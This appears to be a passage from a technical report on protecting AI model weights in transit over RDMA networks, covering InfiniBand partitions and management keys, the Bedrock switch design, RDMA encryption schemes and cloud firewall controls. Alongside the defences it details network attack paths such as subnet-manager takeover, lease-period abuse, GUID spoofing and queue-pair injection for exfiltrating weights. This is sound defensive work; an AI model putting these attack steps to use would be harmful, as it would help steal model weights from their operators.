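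Transfers over NVLink never reach the card, so operators still need NVLink partitions and IMEX channels for those.

### Translating an SELinux label into a card rule

On InfiniBand, SELinux's check on partition keys already turns a label into a rule that the card enforces. RoCE has no equivalent, and Janus's operators write their rules by hand. To generate Janus rules from SELinux labels, a cluster would need the following steps:

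1. When a program connects a queue pair or registers memory, the kernel records the program's label. On RoCE this needs a new security hook.
2. A trusted service on each server sends the label, the queue pair number and the address range to the controller.
3. The controller checks whether the SELinux policy lets the program at one end read or write the memory at the other.
4. If it does, the controller installs a rule that allows this operation between the two machines. The DPUs deny all other transfers.
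5. When the connection closes or the policy changes, the controller removes the rule, before the card can give the same queue pair number to another program.

Janus provides the controller, the rule language and a fast way to update rules, but no link to SELinux. Neither Chen and colleagues nor NVIDIA describes one. Such a link would slow connection setup, because a new connection could not carry data until its rule was in place.

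The labels would still come from the host's kernel. An intruder who controls only the serving program could not change them, but one who controls the kernel could send any label. The operator should therefore keep some fixed rules on the DPU that limit the whole server, whatever labels its kernel sends.

NVIDIA's DOCA Vault, which runs on the BlueField-4 card, comes close to a label check for files. NVIDIA says it decides whether a particular process may open, read or write a particular file. NVIDIA's *DOCA SNAP Virtio-fs Service Guide* explains that the card presents network storage to the host as a local file system, while the real storage connection stays on the card. Every file request therefore passes through the card. Vault identifies the process behind each request using Argus, which reads the kernel's records in the host's memory.

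NVIDIA states that Vault keeps enforcing its policy even if an attacker compromises the host's operating system. Enforcement does continue, because it runs on the card, but an attacker who controls the kernel could falsify the records that identify the process. Vault covers only files because it depends on the file-sharing protocol virtio-fs, according to *vera bluefield 4 stx*. That page's author helped design a storage company's system around the product, which NVIDIA launched in May 2026. Vault could stop a log collector from opening the weight files, but it does not check what the serving program sends over RDMA after loading them.

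Requests could also carry a label as a number, similar to 1RMA's process number. If the kernel driver gave the card a number for the program's SELinux label, the card could add it to every request, and the receiving card could compare it with the label of the memory region. The cluster would then no longer need a separate rule for each connection. RoCE packets have no field for such a number, so the standard and the cards at both ends would have to change.

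## Can switches and the fabric manager enforce access rules?

Network switches can stop a server from exchanging RDMA traffic with machines outside its group, even if an intruder controls the server's operating system. InfiniBand switches do this by checking the partition key (PKey) in each packet. On Ethernet, a research system called Bedrock can also restrict which memory a remote machine may read or write, and it logs every request. However, Bedrock was built for a programmable switch chip that Intel no longer sells, and the switches in current AI clusters can do only part of its work.

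### How InfiniBand switches enforce partitions

The subnet manager, which configures an InfiniBand network, writes a table of permitted PKeys into every port. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* explains that the receiving card discards any packet whose PKey is not in its table. The switch connected to a server can make the same check, but only if the administrator turns it on. SELinux can also control which processes may use each key.

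The switch's check matters most when the server's user has administrator rights. Oracle gives cloud customers these rights on servers with InfiniBand and puts each customer's cluster in its own partition. Its network cards accept only signed firmware, so customers cannot install a version that ignores PKeys. Its switches check packets entering from and leaving for a server, and report mismatches to the subnet manager. These checks also cover requests that a GPU posts without the kernel's help.

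Fifteen of the PKey's 16 bits identify the partition. The remaining bit marks a port as a full or limited member, and two limited members cannot communicate with each other. Every port belongs to the default partition, because the subnet manager uses it to reach them. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* therefore recommends making all servers limited members of the default partition. If they were full members, any two servers could exchange data through it, regardless of what other partitions the administrator had created.

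An administrator could use the same feature for weights. If the storage server is a full member of a partition and the serving machines are limited members, each serving machine can fetch weights but cannot pass them to another serving machine through that partition. Limited members can still send data to full members, although the notes to one of NVIDIA's diagrams suggest that they can only receive it. If a model is split across several servers, those servers also need a partition in which they can communicate with each other, and weights could travel through it.

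A partition is much coarser than an SELinux label, because it covers every process behind a port. The switch does not distinguish reads from writes within a partition.

### Keys that protect the network's configuration

The subnet manager sends its commands over the network it manages, so an intruder who could impersonate it could change the partitions. Oracle's *InfiniBand Security* warns that an InfiniBand network is only as secure as its least secure host, and that partitioning does not protect the network itself.

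The main defence is the management key (M_Key), a 64-bit number that the subnet manager stores in each device. The device then rejects configuration commands that lack the key. Like an rkey, an M_Key is a plain number and plays no part in encryption. NVIDIA recommends the following settings:

| Setting | Purpose | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|
| M_Key per port | Someone who learns one port's key cannot configure the others | On |
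| Protection level | At level 0, a device reveals its key to anyone who asks for its port information; at level 2, it requires the key for every command | 2 |
| Lease period | After reporting a wrong key, a device waits this long for the subnet manager to respond, then stops requiring the key | 60 seconds |
| Key update | Limits how long a stolen key works | Every 24 hours |
| Subnet manager key and allowed list | Stops an unknown subnet manager from taking over | A random key and a list of approved devices |
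| Management packet blocker | The card's firmware stops the host from sending or receiving the subnet manager's type of packet | On for every host that does not run a subnet manager |

The lease period lets a replacement subnet manager recover the network after a failure, but an intruder could exploit it by sending a wrong key while the subnet manager is down, waiting a minute, and then configuring the unprotected device. The packet blocker stops this attack at the intruder's own server. Oracle therefore turns the blocker on and locks the setting with a private key before a customer receives the server. It also limits the rate of other management requests so that customers cannot overload the subnet manager.

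### False hardware identities

The subnet manager uses a card's GUID, a 64-bit hardware identifier, to decide which partitions the card belongs to. NVIDIA says GUIDs help prevent impersonation because the hardware maintains them, but warns in the same guide that an untrusted card could report a false one. Oracle's engineers found that anyone with administrator rights on a server could change its card's GUID.

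If an intruder copies the GUID of a storage server that holds weights, the subnet manager detects the duplicate and disables both cards. This protects the weights but takes the real server off the network. If the real server is already offline, there is no duplicate to detect, and the intruder's card could join the server's partitions.

A static topology file prevents both outcomes. It lists which GUID should appear at each switch port, so the subnet manager can disable only the port where the impostor is connected. Oracle records the GUIDs while it tests racks at the factory and generates the file automatically. An operator who maintains the file by hand has to update it every time a card or cable moves.

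### If an intruder controls the subnet manager

None of these settings helps if an intruder takes over the subnet manager. The intruder could add another machine to the weights partition, and the cards and switches would enforce the new membership. SELinux on the serving machine would still let the serving program use the partition, because the partition's PKey and label would not have changed.

A stolen configuration file can be almost as damaging. According to the manual for NVIDIA's network management software, the subnet manager calculates each port's M_Key by hashing the port's GUID with a single key in that file. Anyone who has the file and knows the GUIDs could calculate every M_Key. With periodic updates turned on, the subnet manager generates random keys instead, so a stolen set expires within a day. But NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Security* shows that the subnet manager normally saves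 the current keys in files on its own host, so an intruder who keeps access to that host can read each new set.

The subnet manager therefore needs at least as much protection as the storage server. An operator can run it on a dedicated machine and keep a separate record of each partition's members. Oracle regularly compares such a record with the subnet manager's configuration. This comparison would reveal an unauthorised member unless the intruder also falsified the subnet manager's responses.

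### How Bedrock identifies the sender

Xing and colleagues designed Bedrock in 2022 for RoCE v2, which has no subnet manager. Bedrock runs on a switch that operators can program in P4, a language that specifies which packet fields the switch reads and what it does with them. The switch would normally sit at the top of a rack and check all traffic to and from the rack's servers.

Bedrock first ties each server's IP address to the switch port where its packets should enter the network. If an intruder with administrator rights on another machine forges the victim's address, the packets enter through the wrong port and the switch drops them. If the intruder uses the machine's real address, the receiving card rejects the packets because they do not match the victim's connection.

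This check cannot separate two programs on one machine, because their packets enter through the same port. RoCE packets also omit the sender's queue pair number, so Bedrock puts it in the field meant for the destination's number.

Suppose a serving program's queue pair 17 is connected to queue pair 201 on a storage server. An intruder on the same client machine creates queue pair 18 and tries to send packets to 201:

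1. Bedrock uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel, to record which process owns each queue pair.
2. When the intruder enters 201 as the destination, the eBPF program replaces it with 18.
3. The intruder's packets leave the machine with 18 in the destination field, and the serving program's packets leave with 17.
4. The switch has a table of connections that the storage server has set up. It finds 17 there and changes the field to 201 before delivering the packet. The table does not link 18 to 201, so the intruder's packets cannot reach the serving program's connection.

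The client's kernel takes part only when a program creates or connects a queue pair. Xing and colleagues found that connection time increased from 7.04 to 7.11 milliseconds.

The eBPF program records process IDs, but it runs at a point where the kernel can also read each process's SELinux label. Bedrock's access rules apply to groups of queue pairs, so a developer could create one group per label and have the switch enforce rules by label. Xing and colleagues did not build this. An intruder who controlled the client's kernel could falsify the labels, but the switch would still attribute the packets to that machine.

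### Fitting memory rules into a switch

A Bedrock rule specifies a memory range, a group of queue pairs and an operation. For example, such rules can let serving machines read the weights but allow only an administrator's program to write them. Unlike Janus, Bedrock checks both the first and last address of a request, so a long read cannot run past the end of the permitted range.

It is difficult for a switch to check whether a memory address falls within a range. The check needs a special kind of memory, TCAM, and a switch has only about 10 megabits of it, compared with about 100 megabits of ordinary memory (SRAM). On the chip that Xing and colleagues used, TCAM could compare at most 20 bits at a time, but memory addresses have 48.

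The simplest solution is to split each address into three 16-bit parts. In hexadecimal, the range from 0000FF000000 to 00FF00FFFFFF then becomes three smaller ranges:

| Range | First part | Middle part | Last part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower edge | 0000 | FF00 to FFFF | Any |
| Middle | 0001 to 00FE | Any | Any |
| Upper edge | 00FF | 0000 to 00FF | Any |

A request can start in any of these ranges and end in the same range or a higher one. A single table would need a rule for each of these six combinations.

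Bedrock saves space in three ways. It can ignore the last 12 bits of each address, which limits its precision to 4-kilobyte pages. It looks up the first and last addresses in separate tables and allows the request if both belong to the same permitted block of memory, so it does not have to store combinations of the two. It also groups rules whose addresses begin with the same bits, and stores those bits in the more plentiful SRAM.

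With memory sizes from three real workloads, these methods let the switch hold from 26 per cent more rules than the simple design to several times more. Those workloads contained many small objects. Model weights usually occupy a few large blocks, so their rules should need much less space.

### Bedrock's test results

Xing and colleagues tested Bedrock with a Tofino switch and servers with 25-gigabit network cards. They ran nine kinds of attack, including most of those in *ReDMArk*. Bedrock blocked forged packets and requests that broke its memory rules. It also stopped a user from taking more than 1,000 queue pairs. Without this limit, the attacker took more than 20,000 in 80 seconds.

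Bedrock slowed legitimate traffic very little. In a standard database benchmark, requests took 3.2 per cent longer on average and throughput fell by 1.0 per cent. With request sizes from the three real workloads, requests took 2.94 per cent longer and throughput fell by 0.09 per cent.

In Chen and colleagues' comparison with Janus, Bedrock lost far more throughput on small packets. That test used a 200-gigabit link, so the two results come from quite different conditions. Chen and colleagues also list packet injection and connection floods among the attacks Bedrock cannot stop, but it stopped forms of both in Xing and colleagues' tests.

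Space on the switch is a more serious constraint than speed. Xing and colleagues reported how much of the switch each function used:

| Function | SRAM | TCAM | Units that update stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying senders | 4.17% | 2.08% | 0% |
| Memory rules, at the maximum number | 10.52% | 68.75% | 0% |
| Monitoring | 26.56% | 7.64% | 27.08% |
| Logging | 12.29% | 11.46% | 68.75% |
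| Total | 53.54% | 89.93% | 95.83% |

They describe this use as reasonable, but running all four functions would leave little room on the switch for other features.

Bedrock blocked the same attacks when run on a programmable network card, but throughput fell by up to 53 per cent, compared with at most 3.2 per cent on the switch. At the list prices in the paper, the card cost $13.80 for each gigabit per second of capacity and the switch $2.70.

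### A log of remote reads

Bedrock's switch can record remote reads that do not appear in a server's own logs, because every request from another machine passes through the switch. For each request, it sends details such as the queue pair, the memory address and the operation to a separate log server, but it does not copy the data being transferred.

This keeps the log small. Stealing the one-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier example takes at least 466 read requests. Bedrock puts eight requests in each log packet, so it would record the whole theft in about 59 packets. In Xing and colleagues' tests, receiving the log used less than 90 per cent of one processor core.

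The log would show which machine read the memory, when, and from which addresses, and an intruder who controlled only the two servers could not delete it. If the server also logged memory registrations, an investigator could match those addresses to the program that owned them. This would be stronger evidence than port counters, but it would not show what the memory contained.

The switch could also stop a theft in progress. Each read request includes the amount of data to be read, so the switch can add up the requested bytes before the data leave the server. Bedrock already does this to stop users from overloading a card. If a serving machine normally sends out only a few gigabytes a minute, a limit at that level would stop the example theft after its first few requests. An intruder could stay under the limit by reading slowly, and a cluster whose servers regularly read whole models from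 one another would need a higher limit.

Commercial switches offer something less complete. In April 2026, the switch maker Arista published Hornsberger's description of a feature that exports records of RoCE v2 traffic from a sample of packets. A switch that sampled one packet in 10,000 would probably miss all 466 read requests, but it would catch about 24,000 of the packets that carried the checkpoint back. Those packets would show which machines exchanged the data but not the memory addresses, which read replies do not include.

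### What Bedrock requires

Bedrock assumes the switches and the rest of the network are trustworthy. An intruder who controlled the switch could remove the rules and falsify the log. Traffic that stays inside a server also bypasses the switch, unless the operator diverts it.

Replacing queue pair numbers also invalidates RDMA's checksum, which covers them. The switch would have to recalculate the checksum, which programmable switches cannot easily do. Xing and colleagues turned it off and argued that Ethernet's checksum makes it redundant. But Ethernet's checksum protects a packet on only one link at a time, while RDMA's protects it from one card to the other. Without RDMA's checksum, an error inside a switch could corrupt weights or gradients unnoticed. Bedrock's memory rules and log don't change the packets, so an operator could use them with the checksum on.

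### What replaced the programmable switch?

The Tofino chip that Bedrock ran on is no longer in production. Intel first stopped developing new versions but said it would keep selling the existing ones, according to a reply to alvin2022's forum question, *Suggestion for p4 programmable switches other than Intel Tofino*. Intel (2024) announced in August that it would discontinue those too, with final orders in October 2024 and final shipments in February 2025. *Intel's Tofino P4 Software is Now Open Source* (Chatterjee, 2025) announced the release of the chip's software six weeks before shipments ended. Researchers can still study and extend Bedrock, but the chip is a poor choice for a new cluster.

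Some of Bedrock's protections do not need a programmable switch:

| Bedrock function | Closest alternative on current equipment |
|---|---|
| Tie each IP address to a switch port | An ordinary access control list on each port |
| Separate reads from writes | A switch filter on the RDMA operation code, where available |
| Restrict memory ranges | Rules on the network card, as in Janus |
| Separate programs on one machine | A virtual card with its own address for each user |
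| Log every request | Sampled traffic records |

The first of these is widely available. NVIDIA's *Access Control List (ACL)*, for its Onyx switch software, describes lists that match the source and destination addresses of packets entering a port. An operator could use these lists to block forged addresses, by allowing only the server's assigned address on each port, and to limit RoCE traffic to approved machines.

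Some newer switches can also read RDMA headers. Juniper's *Dynamic Load Balancing (DLB)* shows how the QFX5240, a switch for AI clusters, can match a packet's RDMA operation code or destination queue pair. Juniper uses these matches to spread traffic across links, not for security, but its configuration guide says the switch can also accept or reject packets based on fields the operator chooses. An operator should therefore be able to block certain RDMA operations, but should test this on the installed software first.

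On an ordinary reliable connection, operation codes 6 to 11 are writes and 12 is a read request. A filter that rejected packets with codes 6 to 11 bound for a storage server would stop other machines from using RDMA writes to change the weights stored there. Rejecting packets with code 12 bound for the serving machines would stop other machines from reading the copies in their memory. This would also block the remote reads that CoRD cannot check. A compromised serving program could still write or send the weights out, so the operator would also need to limit the addresses it can reach.

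## What does encrypting RDMA traffic protect?

Encryption can stop someone on the network from reading weights in transit, changing them or forging requests for them, but it doesn't stop a program that has the keys from sending weights it shouldn't. In the earlier checkpoint example, the compromised serving program could still send the whole terabyte to the intruder's second machine over an encrypted connection.

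How much encryption adds to access control depends on who shares each key. A key that covers a whole server shows only which server sent a packet. A key for one connection or one job can also act as a permission, because programs without it cannot take part in that connection or job.

### Why the network card has to encrypt

On the web, software at each end encrypts and decrypts the data. This works poorly for one-sided RDMA, as Taranov (2021) explained in *sRDMA*, a talk to the OpenFabrics Alliance, because the receiving card completes a read or write by itself and no software on that machine can check the request first. If programs kept weights encrypted in registered memory and the reader decrypted them, an eavesdropper couldn't read the weights. But the rkey and address would still travel in plain text, and an attacker could forge a write or replay an old one.

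With two-sided messages, the receiving program can verify the data, but only after the network card has accepted the packet and used up some of the connection's resources. Verification also takes processor time that RDMA was meant to save.

The paper of the same name, by Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2020), therefore moves the cryptography into the card. A program creates a "secure" queue pair, gives the card a secret key, and chooses whether to authenticate only the headers, authenticate the whole packet, or also encrypt the data. A write then works like this:

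1. The sending card calculates an authentication code from the packet and the key, and adds it to the packet. If the program asked for encryption, the card also encrypts the data.
2. The receiving card finds the key for that queue pair and checks the code.
3. If the code is correct, the card writes the data into memory.

An attacker could copy a valid packet and send it again, so each code must also depend on a number that never repeats. RDMA's 24-bit sequence number is too short, because a card that sends 200 million packets a second uses every value in about 80 milliseconds. With sRDMA, both cards count in 64 bits but transmit only the last 24, and the receiver works out the rest from the order of the packets.

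Taranov compares the overhead with that of IPsec, the standard encryption for internet traffic, for N connections:

| Design | Key storage | Counter storage | Extra header on each packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec | 16 × N bytes | 16 × N bytes | 32 bytes |
| sRDMA | 16 × N bytes | 10 × N bytes | 16 bytes |
| sRDMA with one key per protection domain | 16 bytes | 10 × N bytes | 16 bytes |

In the last design, the card derives each connection's key from the domain's key, the port addresses and the queue pair numbers at both ends. This cuts storage for 100,000 connections from 2.6 megabytes to 1 megabyte. The extra header adds 0.4 per cent to a packet with 4,096 bytes of data and 25 per cent to one with 64 bytes, so the overhead matters more for mixture-of-experts models than for bulk copies of weights.

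The sRDMA prototype ran on Broadcom's Stingray, a programmable network card with eight Arm cores. A card with dedicated circuits could be faster, but its maker would have to add support for sRDMA's packets.

### IPsec over RoCE identifies only the server

Operators can already buy cards that encrypt RoCE traffic with IPsec. Mellanox offered this on its ConnectX-6 Dx card in 2020. An administrator sets a policy for each pair of IP addresses, and the cards encrypt the packets between them. Programs need no changes and never handle the keys. Native InfiniBand does not support IPsec.

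IPsec stops forgeries from a third machine, but *NeVerMore* shows that it does not protect users of the same machine from each other. Taranov and colleagues set up an IPsec channel between two ConnectX-6 Dx cards, then used the duplicate queue pair described earlier to inject packets into another user's connection from an ordinary account. The forged packets travelled between the same two addresses as the victim's, so the card encrypted them itself and the researchers did not need the IPsec key.

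Port numbers cannot distinguish the two users either. RoCE always uses the same destination port, and its source port can be any number. The queue pair number would at least identify the connection, but IPsec treats it as part of the data.

A separate key for each connection would close this gap. The intruder's queue pair would not have the victim's key, so the receiving card would reject its packets. However, Taranov and colleagues expect that sRDMA could not authenticate separate congestion notices, because they have no sequence number.

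### Google's PSP and 1RMA

Google encrypts almost all its traffic in transit. Encrypting it in software took about 0.7 per cent of the company's processing power, according to *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022). Google designed the PSP Security Protocol to move this work to network cards.

PSP gives each connection its own key without requiring the receiving card to store them all. The card derives the key for each incoming packet from a single secret device key and information in the packet's header. The Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* explains that nobody should be able to read the device key out of the card, and that operators usually replace it every day. The card keeps the previous device key so that existing connections can continue. With daily replacement, a connection's key works for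 one to two days, and a permission based on it would expire without anyone having to withdraw it.

Google uses PSP in its offload processors, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*. Linux's PSP interface currently supports only TCP, so it does not protect RDMA traffic.

Google's 1RMA card encrypts every transfer at the card's full speed. Singhvi and colleagues object to encryption on standard RDMA cards because it ties keys to connections, so a program has to reconnect to change a key. In 1RMA, changing a region's key has no more overhead than an ordinary write. Requests that use the old key then fail with an authentication error. If the owner sends clients their new keys in advance, the interruption lasts only one network round trip.

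Frequent key changes also force clients to authenticate again, and an operator can log each time they do. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* (Kornfeld Simpson, Szekeres and colleagues, 2020) lists unauditable data accesses among RDMA's security problems. A log of issued keys would partly solve this by showing which process could read the weights during a given period, but it would not show how much the process read.

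### Ultra Ethernet's secure domains

Ultra Ethernet is an industry standard for AI and supercomputing networks that replaces RoCE's transport protocol with its own. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) traces it to 2022, when datacentre operators recognised the limits of InfiniBand and RoCE for large AI workloads. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium published version 1.0 in June 2025 and the current version, 1.0.3, on 16 July 2026. The *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list only one change to the encryption layer, which clarifies how cards prepare one of its inputs.

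Encryption is optional in Ultra Ethernet. When an operator turns it on, network cards belong to secure domains, which are groups of cards that share a secret. A management service creates each domain, admits and removes cards, and distributes the keys. The keys stay in a part of the card that users' programs cannot access.

A domain can cover one job or several. It can also cover a server and its clients, with a different key for each client so clients cannot decrypt one another's traffic. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium suggests this arrangement for inference clusters that serve models from different customers on the same accelerators.

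Ultra Ethernet also has a job number (JobID) that a trusted part of the sending machine must assign or validate. The trusted part can be the network card or, if the operator trusts it, the operating system. For every access to a buffer, the receiving card must check that the job may use that buffer, even with encryption off. With encryption on, the card must also check that the packet's secure domain may use the program's endpoint. If this second check fails, the card drops the message without replying.

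The JobID could serve as the label number that RoCE packets lack. The specification lets operators assign JobIDs however they like, so an operator could give different JobIDs to programs with different SELinux labels.

These checks do not separate processes within a job. Encryption also leaves congestion marks unprotected, so an intruder who controls a switch could still slow traffic.

A secure domain's key quickly reaches its usage limit on a fast network. The specification reports an agreed limit of 2²⁷ to 2³⁴·⁵ packets per key, depending on the security assumptions. A card sending full 4,096-byte packets at 400 gigabits per second would reach the lower limit in 11 seconds and the upper one in about 33 minutes. In one mode, cards can derive new keys from a packet counter without contacting the management service each time.

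Ultra Ethernet cards are arriving, but a buyer should ask the manufacturer whether a card implements secure domains. AMD's 400-gigabit Pensando Pollara 400 card is "Ultra Ethernet ready", according to Lockwood in *Ultra Ethernet*. Broadcom (2026) lists Ultra Ethernet's group keys among the security options for AI networks, in a presentation that includes its 800-gigabit Thor Ultra card. Neither description establishes that the card implements secure domains. Rambus sells card makers an encryption engine for Ultra Ethernet that runs at up to 1.6 terabits per second. It expects cards that support both Ultra Ethernet and RoCE to need IPsec as well.

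### Encrypting in the switch

An operator with older cards might prefer to encrypt in the network. In May 2026, *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* described AES-128 encryption for RDMA packets on a Tofino, the type of programmable switch that Bedrock used. Tofino has no encryption circuits, so the switch replaces most of the calculation with table lookups and sends each packet through its pipeline ten times for every 16 bytes of data.

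| Data in each packet | Highest throughput with almost no packet loss |
|---|---|
| 16 bytes | 0.37 Gb/s |
| 32 bytes | 0.76 Gb/s |
| 64 bytes | 1.83 Gb/s |
| 128 bytes | 1.90 Gb/s |

The switch lost 18 per cent of packets at only 0.03 gigabits per second when each packet held 256 bytes. The program for 384 bytes did not compile. A full RDMA packet carries 4,096 bytes of data and would need 2,560 passes.

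For AI clusters, these results do not support the paper's claim that the system is viable for production use. Even at 1.9 gigabits per second, sending the 140 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would take about ten minutes, compared with eleven seconds on a 100-gigabit card. In one test, the switch encrypted data nearly four times as fast as a server, but the server was running a Python script, so the comparison may overstate the switch's advantage.

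The protection is also weak. The switch encrypts each 16-byte block separately, so identical blocks encrypt identically, which could leave patterns in the weights visible. Nothing detects altered or replayed packets. The sending server transmits the weights to the switch unencrypted, and the receiving server has to decrypt them in software. Encryption in the network card avoids these problems and is much faster.

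### Can keys carry access decisions?

Keys can carry MAC decisions if the administrator's policy determines who receives them. Most of these designs leave that choice to someone else or make each key cover too much:

| Design | What one key covers | Who controls its distribution |
|---|---|---|
| IPsec over RoCE | All RoCE traffic between two IP addresses | Administrator |
| PSP in Linux | One direction of a TCP connection | The programs at both ends |
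| sRDMA | One connection | The programs at both ends |
| 1RMA | One process's use of a memory region, for one type of operation | The program that owns the memory |
| Ultra Ethernet | A secure domain, or one client's traffic with a server | Management service |

Singhvi and colleagues let applications manage their own keys so they don't have to trust the cloud's software. This protects customers from one another, but it is not mandatory access control, because a compromised serving program that owned the weights' memory region could issue a key to the intruder's machine. In sRDMA, a client can pass its access on to other clients.

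For MAC, the keys should come from a service that the administrator controls, and the program should not be able to read them or pass them on. Ultra Ethernet comes closest to meeting these conditions. An operator could connect it to SELinux as follows:

1. When a program sets up an endpoint, the kernel reports the program's SELinux label to the management service.
2. The service checks whether the policy allows that label in the secure domain for weights.
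3. If it does, the service sends the key to the network card, and the kernel's driver links the program's endpoint to the domain.
4. If the policy changes, the service issues a new key to the machines that still have permission.

The specification does not define this link, so the operator would have to build it. Linux has a precedent in labelled IPsec, which attaches SELinux labels to the keys for ordinary network traffic and checks whether a process may use them. The kernel makes that check as it handles the traffic, so the check does not cover RDMA.

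Withdrawing a key would take longer than dropping packets at the card. During a key change, cards accept both the old and new keys for a transition period, so a machine that has lost permission could keep communicating until that period ends. If several programs on a machine use the domain, the operator would also have to unlink the endpoint of the program that lost permission, because the others still need the key.

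The operator would also have to block unencrypted connections. Ultra Ethernet cards must support encrypted and unencrypted services at once, so a compromised program could send weights over an unencrypted connection to a machine outside the domain. The kernel could refuse to create such connections, or the network could drop their packets. An intruder who controlled the kernel could report a false label or use another program's endpoint.

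Like an InfiniBand partition, a secure domain for weights should have only members that are entitled to them.

### What encryption hides from switches

IPsec encrypts the RDMA headers along with the data, so switches cannot read them. A switch therefore cannot distinguish reads from writes, and Bedrock could not enforce its memory rules or log the addresses that a remote machine reads. Port counters and rules based on IP addresses still work. A network card can also check the RDMA fields before it encrypts outgoing packets and after it decrypts incoming ones.

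With sRDMA, a switch can still read the operation code and destination queue pair, because the card authenticates that header without encrypting it. But if the switch changed the header, the authentication code would become invalid. Bedrock's method of identifying senders would therefore fail, because it replaces queue pair numbers.

Ultra Ethernet lets operators leave parts of the transport headers unencrypted for inspection, as Rambus points out, but an eavesdropper can then read those fields too. Operators can also use MACsec, which encrypts each network link separately. Every switch decrypts the packets and can inspect all their fields, so an intruder who takes over a switch can read the weights.

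Keeping model weights secret on the network usually matters more than detailed filtering in switches. An operator can encrypt traffic between network cards, enforce detailed rules on the cards, and use the switches to restrict which addresses may communicate.

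## Which controls do cloud providers offer for RDMA?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft let customers choose which machines may exchange RDMA traffic, but none documents a rule that separates reads from writes or one program from another. Their defaults differ. On Google's RDMA networks, every machine can reach every other until the customer adds rules. Amazon requires the customer to allow traffic between the machines in a group, and Microsoft keeps RDMA within the group in which the customer deployed the machines.

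Customers set these controls through the provider's management interface, outside the virtual machine (VM). An intruder who takes over a VM's operating system can turn off SELinux there, but needs cloud credentials to change the provider's controls.

### Google's firewall for RoCE

Google puts RDMA on its own virtual networks, which it calls VPC (Virtual Private Cloud) networks. A machine's ordinary network cards have to join a different VPC network. According to Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles*, the type of machine determines whether the customer can use a firewall on the RDMA network:

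| Machines | RDMA transport | Firewall rules |
|---|---|---|
| A3 Ultra, A4 and A4X virtual machines | RoCE v2 | Yes, with restrictions |
| A4X Max, which customers rent as whole physical servers | RoCE v2 | None |
| H4D virtual machines | Falcon | None |

All of these networks allow all traffic by default. Ordinary Google networks deny incoming traffic by default, as Google Cloud's firewall migration guide shows, so an administrator used to them could easily leave an RDMA network open. Tightening the ordinary firewall does not protect RoCE networks, because they accept only a separate type of policy.

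Google Cloud's firewall documentation restricts what a RoCE rule can contain:

- The rule covers incoming traffic only.
- The source is either every address or the machines with a given secure tag.
- A rule for every address can allow or deny traffic, but a rule for a tag can only allow it.
- The rule applies to all protocols and ports.

A secure tag is a label that an administrator attaches to a VM, so it works somewhat like an SELinux label for a whole machine. Google advises customers to deny all traffic first, then allow particular tags with higher-priority rules. Suppose some VMs store weights and others serve the model. With invented tags, the policy could be:

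| Order | Receiving machines | Source | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | serving | weight-store | Allow |
| 2 | weight-store | serving | Allow |
| 3 | All | Every address | Deny |

Serving machines can now fetch weights but can't pass them to each other or to a development machine on the same network. If a model is split across several serving machines, another rule must allow those machines to communicate, as with InfiniBand partitions.

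The policy needs the first two rules because the firewall is stateless, so it checks each packet without regard to earlier ones. The administrator cannot make the connection one-way by dropping one of these rules, because a reliable RDMA connection needs acknowledgements from the other end. The serving machines can therefore also send writes to the storage machines. Only the storage machines' memory permissions, or another control such as a rule on the network card, can stop those writes from changing the weights.

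The administrator can isolate a compromised serving machine by removing its tag, because the other machines' rules then no longer allow its packets. This should also stop open connections, since the firewall checks every packet separately, but an operator should test this before an incident.

Google's logs contain little detail about allowed traffic. According to Google Cloud's troubleshooting guide, an allow rule produces one entry when a connection starts, with only the two IP addresses. The one-terabyte theft in the earlier example would therefore produce the same kind of entry as a brief test. Denied packets produce fuller entries, at most once every five seconds. The default rule cannot produce logs, so a customer who wants a record of allowed traffic has to write an explicit rule. Google's RDMA networks also do not support packet mirroring, which would send copies of the traffic to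 a monitoring system.

Customers with A4X Max or H4D machines can keep jobs separate by creating a network for each job. These networks do not support VPN connections or peering, which joins two VPC networks.

### Amazon's security groups

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers RDMA through the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), a network device with its own transport protocol. Programs use it through Libfabric, a library that bypasses the kernel. AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2* lists remote reads and writes as available on most recent machine types. On some GPU machines, the GPU can also start transfers itself.

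AWS customers normally control traffic with security groups, sets of firewall rules for network interfaces. Kernel bypass works on an EFA only if its security group allows all traffic to and from the group itself. AWS's *Get started with EFA and NCCL for ML workloads on Amazon EC2* tells customers to add an inbound and an outbound rule for all traffic, each with the group's own ID as its source or destination. According to a seven-year-old reply on AWS's question site, a rule that allows all traffic to every address is not enough.

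For RDMA, a security group therefore works as a membership list. An administrator cannot allow only some kinds of RDMA traffic between members, but can put training and serving machines in different groups. The setup guides cover the traffic a group must allow between its own members but not how an EFA treats traffic between groups, so the administrator should test that RDMA between the two groups fails.

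The required rules can allow more than RDMA traffic. A standard EFA interface also includes an ordinary network device, and the same security group covers both, so members of the group can reach each other's TCP ports, including those of any administrative services. AWS also offers an EFA-only interface, which has no IP address. An operator should be able to put EFA-only interfaces in the open group and each machine's ordinary interface in a stricter one.

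EFA traffic cannot leave its VPC or its Availability Zone (one of the separate locations within an AWS region), and routers cannot forward it. An intruder taking weights out of the cloud must first move them to an ordinary network interface, where firewalls and packet capture work. Google's RDMA cards have no internet access either. On both clouds, strict outbound rules on the ordinary interfaces of every machine in the group protect against this final transfer, even if RDMA within the group is unrestricted.

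AWS's *Create and attach an Elastic Fabric Adapter to an Amazon EC2 instance* explains that customers can change an EFA's security group but cannot detach the EFA from a running machine. Moving a compromised machine into an empty security group is therefore the obvious way to isolate it without shutting it down. As on Google Cloud, the operator should check in advance that this stops transfers already in progress.

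AWS keeps a better record of allowed traffic than Google does. AWS's *Monitor an Elastic Fabric Adapter on Amazon EC2* shows that VPC flow logs cover EFA traffic if the customer turns them on. Each entry gives the hardware addresses of the two interfaces, the number of packets and bytes, and the start and end times. In the example theft, these entries should show that about a terabyte moved between the two machines, but not which program sent it or whether it consisted of weights.

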